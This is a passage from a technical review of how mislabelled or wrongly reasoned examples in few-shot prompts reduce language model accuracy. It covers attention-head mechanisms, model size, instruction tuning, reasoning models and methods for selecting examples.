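Gao and Gao found that the heads that copy labels give more weight to recent ones, which is one likely source of the harm. The preference grows by 0.5 to 0.85 on a log scale from the first label to the last, so the last label gets 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. If there are five relevant examples and the preference rises evenly by 0.85, the last example gets 29% of the total weight and the first gets 13%, compared with 20% each under equal weighting. If the last two labels are wrong, they hold 53% of the weight and outweigh the three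 right ones.

About two dozen other heads in Qwen3-4B counteract this by lowering the score of whichever label came last. With 12 examples, they roughly cancel the preference for recent labels on average, and removing them makes the model lean towards the last label. The cancelling is imperfect on individual prompts, and reordering the same examples moved the margin by more than 1 on half of the prompts, enough to change the odds by a factor of 2.7.

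This may be why order effects vary so much between experiments. Kossen and colleagues found that predictions favoured the later labelling on most tasks, while in Liu's prompts one right label at the end outweighed seven others. A wrong label just before the query is probably the riskiest on average, but the balance between the two groups of heads differs between models.

### When every example has the same label

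In Liu's prompts, all eight examples carry the label "cat" and the query describes a dog. Accuracy was 12% or less in all six models, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. The models tested without examples scored 90 to 100%. Accuracy fell similarly for sentiment, temperature and size. The figures cover only queries whose answer is the missing label. The models would trivially get the other half of the queries right, so accuracy over both classes would be about 50%.

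These examples may not have been mislabelled. Liu doesn't print a complete prompt, and defines the condition only as eight examples sharing one label, the opposite of the test answer. If all eight described cats, every label was correct and the prompt only lacked one class. If four described dogs, half the labels were wrong, including all four relevant to the query. Two details suggest mislabelling. The control prompts had correct labels for both classes, and the random seeds reordered a fixed pool of eight examples. If both conditions used the same pool, which Liu doesn't state, half of it must have been mislabelled in the one-label prompts.

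Further tests suggest that the choice of label words matters more than whether they are correct. When all eight examples carried the nonsense label "foo", the models gave "foo" more than 92% of the probability. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, 42 to 67% of the probability went to those five and less than 0.2% to "dog". Liu concludes that a model treats the labels in its examples as the complete list of possible answers.

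That conclusion is too strong for real label words. In the four-class version, leaving "dog" out of the example labels cut Pythia-1B's accuracy on dogs to 1%, but Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B got 44% and 46%. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, removed the right label from the examples on six classification datasets and let the models answer with any word. Average accuracy was 14.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, down from 71.0% with randomly drawn examples, and 48.7% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, down from 77.2%. A missing label lowers accuracy a lot, but models can produce a label they have no example to copy from. Listing the classes in the instruction, as the banking prompts do, should make this easier.

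Liu also applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B. In layers 9 to 11, the decoded answer was right nearly 100% of the time with either balanced or one-sided labels. By layer 14, accuracy had fallen to 49% with balanced labels and 0% with one-sided labels. Liu interprets this to mean that the model computes the right answer and then overwrites it.

A simpler possibility is that the middle layer favoured the word "dog" regardless of the input, which would also score 100% because every query in this test described a dog. Liu checked the reversed task, with all-"dog" labels and cat queries, but the published results cover only the final answers. Halawi and colleagues used calibrated accuracy, which guards against this kind of bias, and in their results the middle layers look much less accurate.

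### What ablation and patching can show

Ablation removes a component, by setting its output to zero or to an average value, to test whether the model needs it. Patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt, to test whether that is enough to change the answer. The two methods can give different results for the same attention heads.

In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention outputs of three layers from a prompt with balanced labels into one with one-sided labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.05 to 0.43, close to the 0.44 it had with balanced labels. In Llama-3.2-1B, it took five layers to recover 89% of the difference. Patching four heads together in Pythia-1B recovered 88%. But setting the heads that most strongly promoted the repeated label to zero left the probability of "dog" near zero, and also lowered accuracy with balanced labels. Those heads can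 produce the effect, but other heads also produce it when those are removed.

Patching can also look more informative than it is. The replacement outputs come from a prompt that leads to a better answer and may carry that answer with them, so a successful patch doesn't prove that the original component caused the error. In a clear example from Gao and Gao, copying everything stored at the label tokens, in every layer, from a prompt with swapped labels reproduces the changed answer exactly. This must happen in any transformer because the two prompts differ only at those tokens, so the result isn't evidence of how the model works. Only patches restricted to certain layers or heads are informative.

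The results of ablating a component depend on what replaces it. Halawi and colleagues warn that zeroing a head whose output is normally far from zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Gao and Gao kept the heads they had identified and replaced the outputs of all the others at the query with their averages on ordinary text. The margin fell from +1.13 to −0.79, no better than when they kept a random set of heads. When they used averages from similar few-shot prompts instead, a slightly larger set of identified heads kept about 60% of the margin, much more than a random set did.

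Attention heads aren't necessarily defective just because removing them restores a model's correct answers. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums in which every answer was one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. They propose that Gemma-2 9B first drafts the ordinary answer. Some heads then detect at each example that the printed answer differs from the draft, and others carry the "add one" rule to the query. With 16 examples, the model followed the altered rule 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six heads with the outputs those heads produce on ordinary sums, the model went back to normal addition in every case.

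A prompt that teaches a new rule has the same form as one with systematically wrong labels, and the two differ only in what the writer intended. Heads that copy unexpected labels help when a company files its messages under unusual categories, but they do harm when an annotator has confused two classes. Halawi and colleagues measured a 1.3-point drop from removing five heads, but they used tasks with conventional labels, where a model can often manage without its examples. The drop could be much larger on tasks whose mapping exists only in the prompt.

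These experiments require access to a model's internal activations, so they are limited to open-weight models. The largest model tested has 20 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. The details differ even among models of similar size. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, later heads and MLPs relay much of what the copying heads collect, while in Llama-3.2-3B the copying heads affect the answer directly. A list of harmful heads from one model therefore doesn't show which heads matter in another.

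## Do larger and newer models resist wrong labels?

A stronger model usually gives better zero-shot answers, so correct examples improve them less. It may also be better at picking up a rule from its examples, including a wrong rule. If correct examples help less and wrong labels hurt more, it takes fewer wrong labels to make the few-shot prompt do worse than a zero-shot one.

The loss from wrong labels need not grow, because in the Bayesian account a learner with a confident prior and a realistic idea of how often labels are wrong would give the wrong ones less weight. Whether larger models do this has to be tested experimentally.

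### Flipped labels and model size

In the best-known experiment, from *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested five families of models from OpenAI and Google on two-class tasks such as classifying film reviews and detecting hate speech. Each prompt had 16 examples per class. The researchers flipped a growing share of the example labels and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that scored 90% with correct labels would therefore score 10% if it fully followed the flipped labels.

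The small models' scores stayed fairly flat and often stayed at or above chance, while the large models followed the flipped labels. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped, an average loss of 0.68 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. GPT-J lost an average of 0.31 points in the tests by Yoo and colleagues, though on different tasks and with shorter prompts.

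Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override what a model learned in training emerges with scale. Size doesn't fully explain the results, because the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance level, and OpenAI never published the size of text-davinci-002. Google's PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison because they share training data and differ only in size. The larger PaLM models also followed flipped labels more, and the lowest score was 31%.

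These results don't include zero-shot scores, so they show how much noise loss grew but not when few-shot prompts became worse than zero-shot prompts. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for Qwen3-VL models, which accept both images and text. The researchers asked the models simple questions about coloured shapes, such as how many circles a picture contained, first without examples and then with 32 examples whose labels had been shuffled. Most of these labels would be wrong because each task had at least six possible answers.

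| Model | Zero-shot | 32 examples with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 63.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 81.1% | 57.5% |

The smallest model did about as well as with no examples, while the largest lost 23.6 points and scored below the smallest. The drop grew with model size across the family. Long prompts can lower accuracy by themselves. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) reports sharp drops from correctly labelled images in some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose with correctly labelled examples, so prompt length is unlikely to explain the loss here.

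A model's ability to follow examples also lets it benefit from correct ones. When pictures contradicted common knowledge, as with a three-legged peacock, 16 correctly labelled examples raised the 235B model's accuracy by 27.2 points and the 32B model's by 15.1.

### Why a model that can't learn the flip still loses accuracy

Small models might seem safer, since they don't adopt a reversed mapping. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* tested this on eight open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and eight classification tasks. Its prompts had an instruction, the class names and up to eight examples, with either correct labels or labels permuted by a fixed rule. It compares each answer with three labels:

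- Truth alignment is the share of answers that match the true label, which is ordinary accuracy.
- Prior alignment is the share that match the model's own zero-shot answer.
- Prompt alignment is the share that match the label implied by the examples' mapping.

A model might label a positive review POS from the instruction alone, while examples with flipped labels imply NEG. An answer of NEG would then count towards prompt alignment but not towards the other two.

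Correct examples change little when zero-shot accuracy is already high. On SST-2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.4% zero-shot and 92.5% with eight correct examples. It was right both times on 86.4% of the reviews, so the examples corrected about 6% of its answers and spoiled about 4%, for a net gain of about 2 points.

The paper's main evidence that small models can't learn a flipped mapping is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. Those two labels always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly. Accuracy is better evidence. A model that fully learned the flip on SST-2 would score about 8%, but with eight flipped examples the lowest score was 37.4%, from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Scores below 50% show that some models partly adopted the flipped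 mapping.

With two classes, prompt alignment is 100% minus accuracy, so it adds information only on tasks with more classes. On news articles with four topics, where each example's label was moved one place along the list, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label 43.9% of the time, the label implied by the examples 20.8% of the time, and neither 35.3% of the time. The implied label made up 37% of its errors, close to the 33% expected from picking a wrong topic at random. The examples lowered accuracy by 32 points from the zero-shot score of 76.0%, but the model learned almost none of the new mapping.

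A model can lose accuracy without learning the wrong rule. On SST-2, the same model's accuracy fell from 90.4% with no examples to 86.6% with one flipped example, 76.4% with two, 68.6% with four and 47.4% with eight. Gao and Gao found that each flipped example reduces the right label's lead, until the examples and the meaning of the label words nearly cancel. The model's answers are then almost useless for telling whether a review is positive. A model that had fully learned the flip would score far lower, but someone who noticed could recover the right answers by swapping the two labels.

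Prompts with eight permuted-label examples scored below zero-shot prompts in 51 of the 64 combinations of model and task, compared with 12 for prompts with eight correctly labelled examples.

### Clean gain and noise loss by model size

Between 1 and 12 billion parameters, the two quantities that determine whether few-shot prompts do better than zero-shot prompts differ with model size. *Semantic Anchors* concludes that size makes no difference in this range, which is true of its override rate because that rate can't vary. The table averages the paper's published scores over the eight tasks. The last column assumes that accuracy falls linearly as the share of wrong labels rises.

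| Model | Zero-shot | 8 correct examples | 8 permuted examples | Clean gain | Noise loss | Share wrong at which few-shot equals zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 43.3% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 23.6 | 15.4 | never |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 74.7% | 79.5% | 67.4% | 4.8 | 12.1 | 40% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 81.1% | 84.4% | 59.6% | 3.3 | 24.8 | 13% |
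| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 63.2% | 79.7% | 47.2% | 16.5 | 32.5 | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% | 9.8 | 26.5 | 37% |

In the Gemma family, the clean gain shrinks with each increase in model size. The noise loss dips slightly from 1 to 4 billion parameters and then doubles. The smallest model does so badly zero-shot that even eight wrong labels help it, probably by showing what kind of answer to give. For the largest model, the gain disappears when about one label in eight is wrong, which is close to the share of suspect labels in BANKING77.

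The 13% break-even share is a rough estimate because it rests on only two points of the curve. Real curves often stay level at first, which would make the share higher. Results also vary widely around the averages. On SST-2, the 4B model scored lower even with correct examples than with none (90.7% against 94.1%), while the 12B model gained 3.5 points.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is further training on tasks written as instructions, and most models in use today have had some form of it. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. Even with every label flipped, no Flan-PaLM model scored below random guessing. Flan-PaLM was also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so it could still learn from examples. When the label words had a meaning, it relied on that meaning more than PaLM did.

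The Llama rows in the table show the same effect on noise loss, which is 6 points lower in the instruction-tuned version. But the clean gain is also nearly 7 points lower, because instruction tuning improved the zero-shot answers. The break-even share therefore drops from 51% to 37%, so the instruction-tuned model's few-shot prompt falls behind zero-shot at a lower share of wrong labels, even though the model resists them better.

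Other kinds of training can undo the resistance. Symbol tuning trains a model to treat the labels in its prompt as arbitrary symbols. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that it restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though its training data had no flipped labels. This ability is useful because some tasks use labels in unusual ways. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), one task swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No" and counted the swapped answers as correct. A model that had only examples in its prompt did badly, while fine-tuned models did much better. The same resistance would protect accuracy if the swapped labels were mistakes.

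The prompt's format also affects accuracy. Most of Liu's results on prompts whose examples all have the same label come from base models, but Liu also tested instruction-tuned ones. With plain-text prompts, their accuracy was 52 to 87 points lower than with balanced labels. Using the chat format from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's training cut that model's gap to 18 points. The benefit varied between model families, so a plain-text test may overstate the harm for some chat models.

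### Examples with wrong reasoning

Many few-shot prompts also show the reasoning that leads to each answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The steps in these examples can be wrong even if the final answer is right.

Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, inserted false steps into worked examples and left the questions and answers correct. One of their tasks was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a step such as "5 + 5 = 10" is wrong. Each example contained eight correct steps plus the false ones. They ran GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 300 questions, five times each.

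| Examples in the prompt | No false steps | Two false steps each | Six false steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 17.5% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 46.4% | 23.2% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 50.5% | 25.6% | 5.7% |

With two false steps, the few-shot prompt loses about half its accuracy but still easily beats zero-shot, because GPT-3.5 could hardly do base-9 addition without examples. With six false steps, one example helps a little, but further examples remove that gain. The scores of 6.0% and 5.7% are too close to the zero-shot score of 7.2% to show that the prompt became worse than zero-shot, but the whole gain from correct examples is gone.

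The harm is clearer on a task where examples add less. GPT-3.5 had to work out how two family members are related from a chain such as "son's sister's uncle". It scored 40.0% zero-shot and 45.7% with three correct examples. Its score fell to 36.7% when each example contained two false steps and to 28.3% when each contained four. The 36.7% score is within sampling error of the zero-shot score, but the 28.3% score is about three standard errors below it.

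Zhou and colleagues also tested correct steps with wrong final answers, giving each of the three examples another's answer. Accuracy fell only from 46.4% to 35.7% on base-9 addition, and from 45.7% to 39.8% on the family task, almost exactly the zero-shot score. The correct steps probably limit the damage because they still show how to reach the right answer. An ordinary classification prompt with wrong labels doesn't include such steps.

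Their results from a second model complicate the idea that stronger models gain less from examples. Gemini-Pro, a Google model from early 2024, scored 12.7% zero-shot on base-9 addition and 88.0% with correct examples, but its score fell by 66.8 points when each example had four false steps. GPT-3.5 gained 39.2 points from correct examples and lost 36.3 when the false steps were added. Stronger models gain less from correct examples only if their zero-shot answers are better, and on this unfamiliar task they barely were.

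### Many wrong examples

The number of examples in a prompt can matter as much as the size of the model. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 40 worked examples that had either correct steps and wrong final answers or wrong steps and correct final answers. With four or five examples, both versions gave about the same results as correct examples.

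With 40 examples, the differences were large. Accuracy dropped most sharply on a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it. The answers are "yes" or "no", so every wrong answer in the examples was the exact reverse of the right one, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned to reverse its own answers. On questions about dates and on school mathematics problems, a wrong answer can be almost anything, so there was no reversed rule to learn. Accuracy on these declined more slowly but had still fallen by nearly half at 40 examples. Examples with wrong steps but right answers also halved accuracy on those two tasks, but made little difference on the coin task.

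This qualifies the claim that small models can't learn flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors* stopped at eight examples and asked for the label directly. Yang and colleagues used five times as many examples, each with correct working followed by the opposite answer, so a model could follow the usual steps and then reverse the result. That is probably much easier than learning that "negative" now means "positive". Their results don't include a zero-shot score at each point, so they show how noise loss grows with the number of examples but not where the few-shot prompt starts to do worse than zero-shot.

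### Models that reason before answering

Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to detect wrong labels. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested this most directly, using DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from early 2025. It gave the model 32 film-review sentences from SST-2 as examples, 16 per class, and made a growing share of the labels wrong. The prompt had no instruction, and the test covered 100 sentences.

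| Share of labels wrong | Accuracy | Average length of reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

With a quarter of the labels wrong, R1 lost 4 points of accuracy, which is only about 1.4 standard errors and could be chance. With half of them wrong, it lost 24 points. Labels that are wrong half the time give no evidence about which way the mapping runs, so a model that ignored them and relied on the reviews should have kept most of its accuracy. With every label wrong, R1 followed the reversed mapping almost perfectly.

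The length of the model's reasoning suggests that the conflict between labels and reviews affected it well before many answers changed. With 25% of the labels wrong, the reasoning was nearly twice as long as with correct labels. It was longest at 75%, when most labels contradicted the reviews but some still matched.

The extra length can include a search for a hidden rule behind the wrong labels. In one published reasoning trace, from a prompt with 75% wrong labels, the model identifies that the labels don't match the sentiment and considers whether they are reversed. It then looks for another pattern and settles on a rule that reviews with an even number of the letter "e" are positive, instead of the simpler explanation that someone had mislabelled the examples. In a related test, R1 received a passage with a false answer to a question. Its reasoning mentioned that the passage might contain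 an error, but R1 gave the passage's answer anyway because the question was based on the passage.

R1 followed the examples far more than Flan-PaLM did in the same kind of test, although both models were trained to follow instructions. The prompt may explain part of the difference. It defined the task only through examples, so following them was reasonable, and an instruction to classify the sentiment of each review might have made R1 less likely to copy wrong labels.

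The experiment didn't measure zero-shot accuracy, so the share of wrong labels at which few-shot prompts do no better than zero-shot prompts is unknown. If zero-shot accuracy were 95%, linear interpolation between the first two rows would put this break-even point at about 19% wrong labels. If it were 97%, the break-even point would be about 6%. Because the task is so easy, the estimate depends on differences of one or two percentage points, which are too small to measure with 100 test sentences.

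Reasoning also did not protect the smaller Qwen3 models against wrong labels in tests by Jiao and colleagues. For images, Wang and colleagues found that turning on reasoning gave no consistent improvement from examples, but they tested it only with correct labels.

### What the older results imply for current models

No published experiment seems to measure how the leading text models of 2026 respond to a known share of wrong labels in a few-shot prompt, or how often their reasoning mentions the errors. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from regression tests by Nguyen and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 weighed a description against a few examples almost ideally when they reasoned first. A model that can do this might also discount a label that contradicts a clear instruction. But the examples in those tests had only small random errors, and R1 can reason at length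 about a wrong label and still follow it.

Older measurements of clean gain are probably too high for current models on familiar tasks, because zero-shot accuracy has risen. Those of noise loss could be too high or too low. Noise loss tends to grow with model size, instruction tuning has sometimes reduced it, and the effect of reasoning on it is unknown for the strongest models. A slope or break-even share measured on GPT-J therefore can't be applied to a model from 2026.

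The older finding least likely to hold is that examples with random labels still beat a zero-shot prompt. Min and colleagues found this with minimal prompts and models that often scored close to chance without examples. Gemma-3-1B still did better with eight examples with permuted labels than with no examples. Gemma-3-12B, which already scored 81% zero-shot, scored 21 points lower with the permuted labels.

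## How do methods for choosing examples cope with wrong labels?

Most of the experiments so far drew their examples at random. People with thousands of labelled texts often use a program to choose the examples for each prompt, which can raise accuracy a great deal when the labels are correct. When some labels are wrong, the choice also determines which errors reach the model and how much influence each has. Kang and colleagues point out that research on choosing examples has overlooked this.

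### What each method looks at

Random selection doesn't depend on an example's text or label, so on average the prompt has the same share of wrong labels as the pool.

Similarity retrieval picks the k pool items whose text is closest to the query, without using their labels. BM25, an older search formula, counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The newer version, often called TopK, converts each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and ranks the pool by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

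The closest texts can be almost identical to one another, which wastes space in the prompt. A determinantal point process, or DPP, avoids this by scoring a whole set of examples at once. For two examples with relevance r₁ and r₂ to the query and similarity s to each other, the score is

r₁² × r₂² × (1 − s²)

The last factor is 0.91 when s is 0.3 and 0.10 when s is 0.95, so a near-copy of an example already in the set is unlikely to be added. A DPP doesn't use the labels either. If the closest example happens to be mislabelled, a DPP will tend to leave out the similar examples that could have outweighed it.

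*Learn to Select* adds a small classifier, RoBERTa, trained on the pool. The method takes the 30 closest texts and re-ranks them by

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × (1 − D)

where D measures how far apart the classifier's label probabilities are for the query and the example. The example's own label doesn't enter the score. A positive review labelled "negative" still looks positive to the classifier, so it keeps its place. Wrong labels matter only if there are enough of them to spoil the classifier's training.

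Trained retrievers use the labels. The best known is EPR, which Rubin, Herzig and Berant introduced in 2021. For each training item, a language model reads one candidate example followed by the item's input, and the candidate's score is the probability the model gives to the item's labelled output. EPR trains a retriever to prefer high-scoring candidates. A mislabelled candidate usually makes the right output less likely, so it gets a low score. But if the training item is mislabelled in the same way, the candidate gets a high score because it leads the model to the same wrong label.

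Other methods score examples by their effect on validation accuracy, meaning accuracy on a separate set of labelled queries. Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, treat each possible set of k examples as one option to try. There are far too many sets to test them all, so their method, CASE, predicts a set's accuracy from a simple formula:

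predicted accuracy = average over validation queries of Σᵢ αᵢ × (similarity of example i to the query)

The sum runs over the examples in the set. CASE runs the model on a promising set, compares the result with the prediction, updates the weights αᵢ and repeats. It needs about a seventh as many model calls as earlier methods of this kind. A mislabelled example should end up with a low weight because prompts containing it score worse, but this depends on the validation labels being right. The effect can also be hard to measure. With 100 validation queries and accuracy near 80%, one measurement has a standard error of 4 points, so a wrong label that lowers accuracy by 2 points can be detected only after many runs.

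| Method | What decides the choice | Effect of a wrong label on the example's score |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | chance | none |
| BM25 and TopK | closeness to the query | none |
| DPP | closeness to the query, with a penalty for overlap | none |
| *Learn to Select* | closeness, and a classifier's predictions from the text | almost none |
| EPR | whether the example made labelled outputs more likely | usually lowers it |
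| CASE | accuracy on validation queries | lowers it, if the effect is large enough to measure |

### What similarity adds when labels are right

Retrieval helps most on tasks that the model can't do well from the instruction alone. Jain, Reps and colleagues (*Exemplar-Derived Soft Prompts for Efficient and Effective Domain Adaptation*, 2025) asked models yes/no questions about molecules, such as whether a compound crosses the blood-brain barrier. They scored each model by the geometric mean of its accuracy on the "yes" cases and on the "no" cases. Over three such tasks, Qwen3-4B averaged 32 when every query had the same examples and 63 when each query had its own retrieved examples. Mistral-7B rose from 45 to 68, but Llama-3.2-3B only from 40 to 45.

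Retrieving examples helps less on familiar tasks. In *Learn to Select*, replacing random examples with ones chosen by TopK raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 74.0% to 92.5% on separating subjective from objective sentences, but only from 95.2% to 96.1% on SST-2. Retrieval also helps less in longer prompts. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which tested the detection of illicit promotion, the gap between retrieved and random examples began to narrow at about 32 examples.

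Much of the benefit of adding the closest examples to a prompt comes directly from their labels. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* tested this on political texts, including reports of violence in Pakistan (12 classes) and sentences from party platforms (49 classes). With the category definitions already in the prompt, adding the closest examples raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 on the first task and from 0.40 to 0.55 on the second. Choosing the most common label among the retrieved examples, without using the language model, recovered 74 to 93% of the improvement.

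If a prompt's advantage comes mostly from the labels of a few neighbours, errors in those labels should cause errors in the answers. The same study tested this by keeping the retrieved texts fixed and swapping two frequent labels, such as "protest" and "rally". Predictions moved towards the swapped labels. Including the written definitions reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

If labelling errors are random, retrieval puts no more wrong labels in the average prompt than random selection does, but it puts them in the prompts for similar queries, where they do the most harm. A random draw from BANKING77 would rarely pick the mislabelled query about how long a new card takes to arrive, but a similarity search would pick it for many customers asking when their card will come.

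### Copying the nearest label

Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, measured how strongly a model follows an example that closely resembles the query. They used customer reviews labelled positive or negative, and scored answers with the channel method. In one test, the prompt contained an example identical to the query, with either the right or the wrong label. GPT-J gave that example's label 90.8% of the time when the label was right and 73.9% when it was wrong. For GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%.

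With two classes, following a wrong label 73.9% of the time means getting only 26.1% of those queries right. In the same paper, GPT-J scored 84.4% with 16 randomly chosen, correctly labelled examples and 73.2% with none. A correctly labelled duplicate therefore adds about 6 points to what random examples achieve, while a mislabelled one takes away 58. If a share r of the duplicates have wrong labels, accuracy is

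90.8 × (1 − r) + 26.1 × r

This score falls below the score for random examples when r exceeds about 10%, and below the zero-shot score when r exceeds about 27%. These thresholds are rough because they combine separate experiments and the score for random examples varied by 2.8 points between draws. Most retrieved examples are also less similar to the query than an exact duplicate. Still, the first threshold is within the range of error rates in the audited datasets.

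Near neighbours with random labels can make a model less accurate than it is zero-shot. Lyu and colleagues took the sentences most similar to each query from a large collection of unlabelled text, gave them random labels and used them as 16 examples. GPT-J scored 62.1% on customer reviews, 11 points below zero-shot. With randomly chosen sentences, also randomly labelled, it scored 77.8%. But the result depends on the scoring method. With direct scoring, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy on these reviews was 50.6%, no better than guessing, and both the similar and the randomly chosen sentences raised it.

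Lyu and colleagues found two changes that reduced copying. They replaced each similar sentence with the one next to it in the original text, which is usually on the same subject but less similar to the query. They also replaced the example labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great", so that the examples didn't contain the exact words the model had to choose from. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 80.1%, above zero-shot, even though the labels were still random. Because both changes make copying harder, they would probably reduce the benefit of retrieval when the labels are correct.

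When Kossen and colleagues put one exact copy of the query among the examples on SST-2, models didn't reliably repeat the copy's label. With four copies they always did, even when the labels were flipped. A group of near-identical texts that an annotator has mislabelled in the same way is therefore more dangerous than a single mislabelled neighbour.

Training can make a model more or less likely to copy answers from its examples. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) studied in-context fine-tuning, which updates a model's weights on prompts that contain examples. The study used four open-weight models, trained on translation, writing database queries, and turning sentences into formal commands. When every training prompt contained the examples most similar to its target, the models became somewhat more likely to copy an answer from an unrelated example. When the training examples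 were random, the models learned to ignore context and gained little even from a close match.

To measure copying, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the query among the examples and shuffled the answers so that none matched its own input. A model that matches inputs would give the answer now attached to the paraphrase. The copy score measures how closely the output resembles any of the other answers. The test is imperfect because the query's correct answer is one of those others, so a model that translates well without copying also scores above zero. Malu and colleagues treat it as a stress test, since no real prompt is shuffled this way.

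Their remedy is to train on a mix of prompts. Some have random examples, some have similar ones, and some have one similar example among random ones, so the model has to learn which examples are relevant. The mixture kept the models accurate with both close and distant examples, without the extra copying. They didn't test classification, and a model trained to rely on the relevant example might still do so when its label is wrong.

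### Wrong answers in text generation

*On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared selection methods on pools of examples in which a known share of the answers were wrong. The tests used Llama2-7B and six datasets: two of general-knowledge questions (NQ and WebQ), two of questions about a passage (SQuAD and SCIQ), and two that ask for code (GeoQuery and NL2Bash). The score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, except on the code datasets, where it is BLEU, a measure of overlap with the reference.

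They made 20%, 40% or 60% of the pool's answers wrong. "Irrelevant" noise replaced an answer with one from a different task, and "relevant" noise replaced it with a plausible but false answer written by GPT-4. One question asked for the smallest unit of an organ, and the correct answer was "cells". When they changed that answer to "Earth", Llama2-7B also answered "Earth" to a similar test question, and when they changed it to "tissues", the model answered "tissues".

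The table averages their scores over the six datasets.

| Selection method | Correct answers | 20% irrelevant | 40% irrelevant | 60% irrelevant | 60% plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.9 | 30.6 | 22.4 | 14.4 | 27.3 |
| TopK | 42.6 | 33.8 | 25.1 | 15.4 | 30.1 |
| DPP | 43.0 | 34.7 | 25.9 | 14.9 | 29.7 |

On average, TopK beat random selection by nearly 7 points when every answer in the pool was correct, by about 3 when 20% of the answers were irrelevant, and by 1 when 60% were. When 60% of the answers were wrong but plausible, it still led by about 3 points. On GeoQuery, TopK scored 44.2 against 28.0 for random selection when all the answers were correct, but it fell behind, with 10.0 against 14.1, when 60% were irrelevant.

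Gao and colleagues also conclude that when the pool is noisy, adding examples doesn't help and may do harm. Their scores for two and eight randomly selected examples show that the effect depends on the noise rate. The next table gives the average scores across the four question-answering datasets.

| Share of wrong answers | Irrelevant: 2 examples | Irrelevant: 8 examples | Plausible: 2 examples | Plausible: 8 examples |
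|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.8 | 41.6 | 34.8 | 41.6 |
| 20% | 31.3 | 31.6 | 33.3 | 37.7 |
| 40% | 25.6 | 17.7 | 30.1 | 30.7 |
| 60% | 19.8 | 7.4 | 27.5 | 23.2 |

At 20% noise, eight examples work as well as two or better. At 60%, eight are much worse than two, and irrelevant answers do the most harm. In classification, several correct labels can outweigh a wrong one because they repeat the same few words. Here every question has its own answer, so correct answers don't reinforce one another in this way. The examples probably show the model how answers relate to questions, so if most of the answers are irrelevant, a longer prompt gives it stronger evidence that there is no relation.

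Even so, the few-shot prompts mostly stayed above zero-shot. Gao and colleagues report a numerical zero-shot score only for the two code datasets, where it averages 7.5. TopK scored 39.9 with correct answers, a clean gain of 32.5 points. At 60% irrelevant noise it scored 10.0, a noise loss of 30.0, which cancels 92% of the gain. Telling the model to think step by step, with no examples, scored 10.1. With 60% plausible wrong answers, TopK still scored 31.2. Llama2-7B can't easily guess the required code format without examples, and even a wrong answer helps if it is in the right format. A classification prompt that lists its classes gains much less from showing the format, so wrong labels can more easily push its score below zero-shot.

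### Local Perplexity Ranking

Gao and colleagues proposed a repair that works with any selection method. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens z₁ … zₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(zᵢ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Wrong answers tend to raise the perplexity of a question-and-answer pair, but only slightly, because some questions are surprising whatever the answer. A hard mathematics question with a correct answer can have a higher perplexity than an everyday question with a wrong one.

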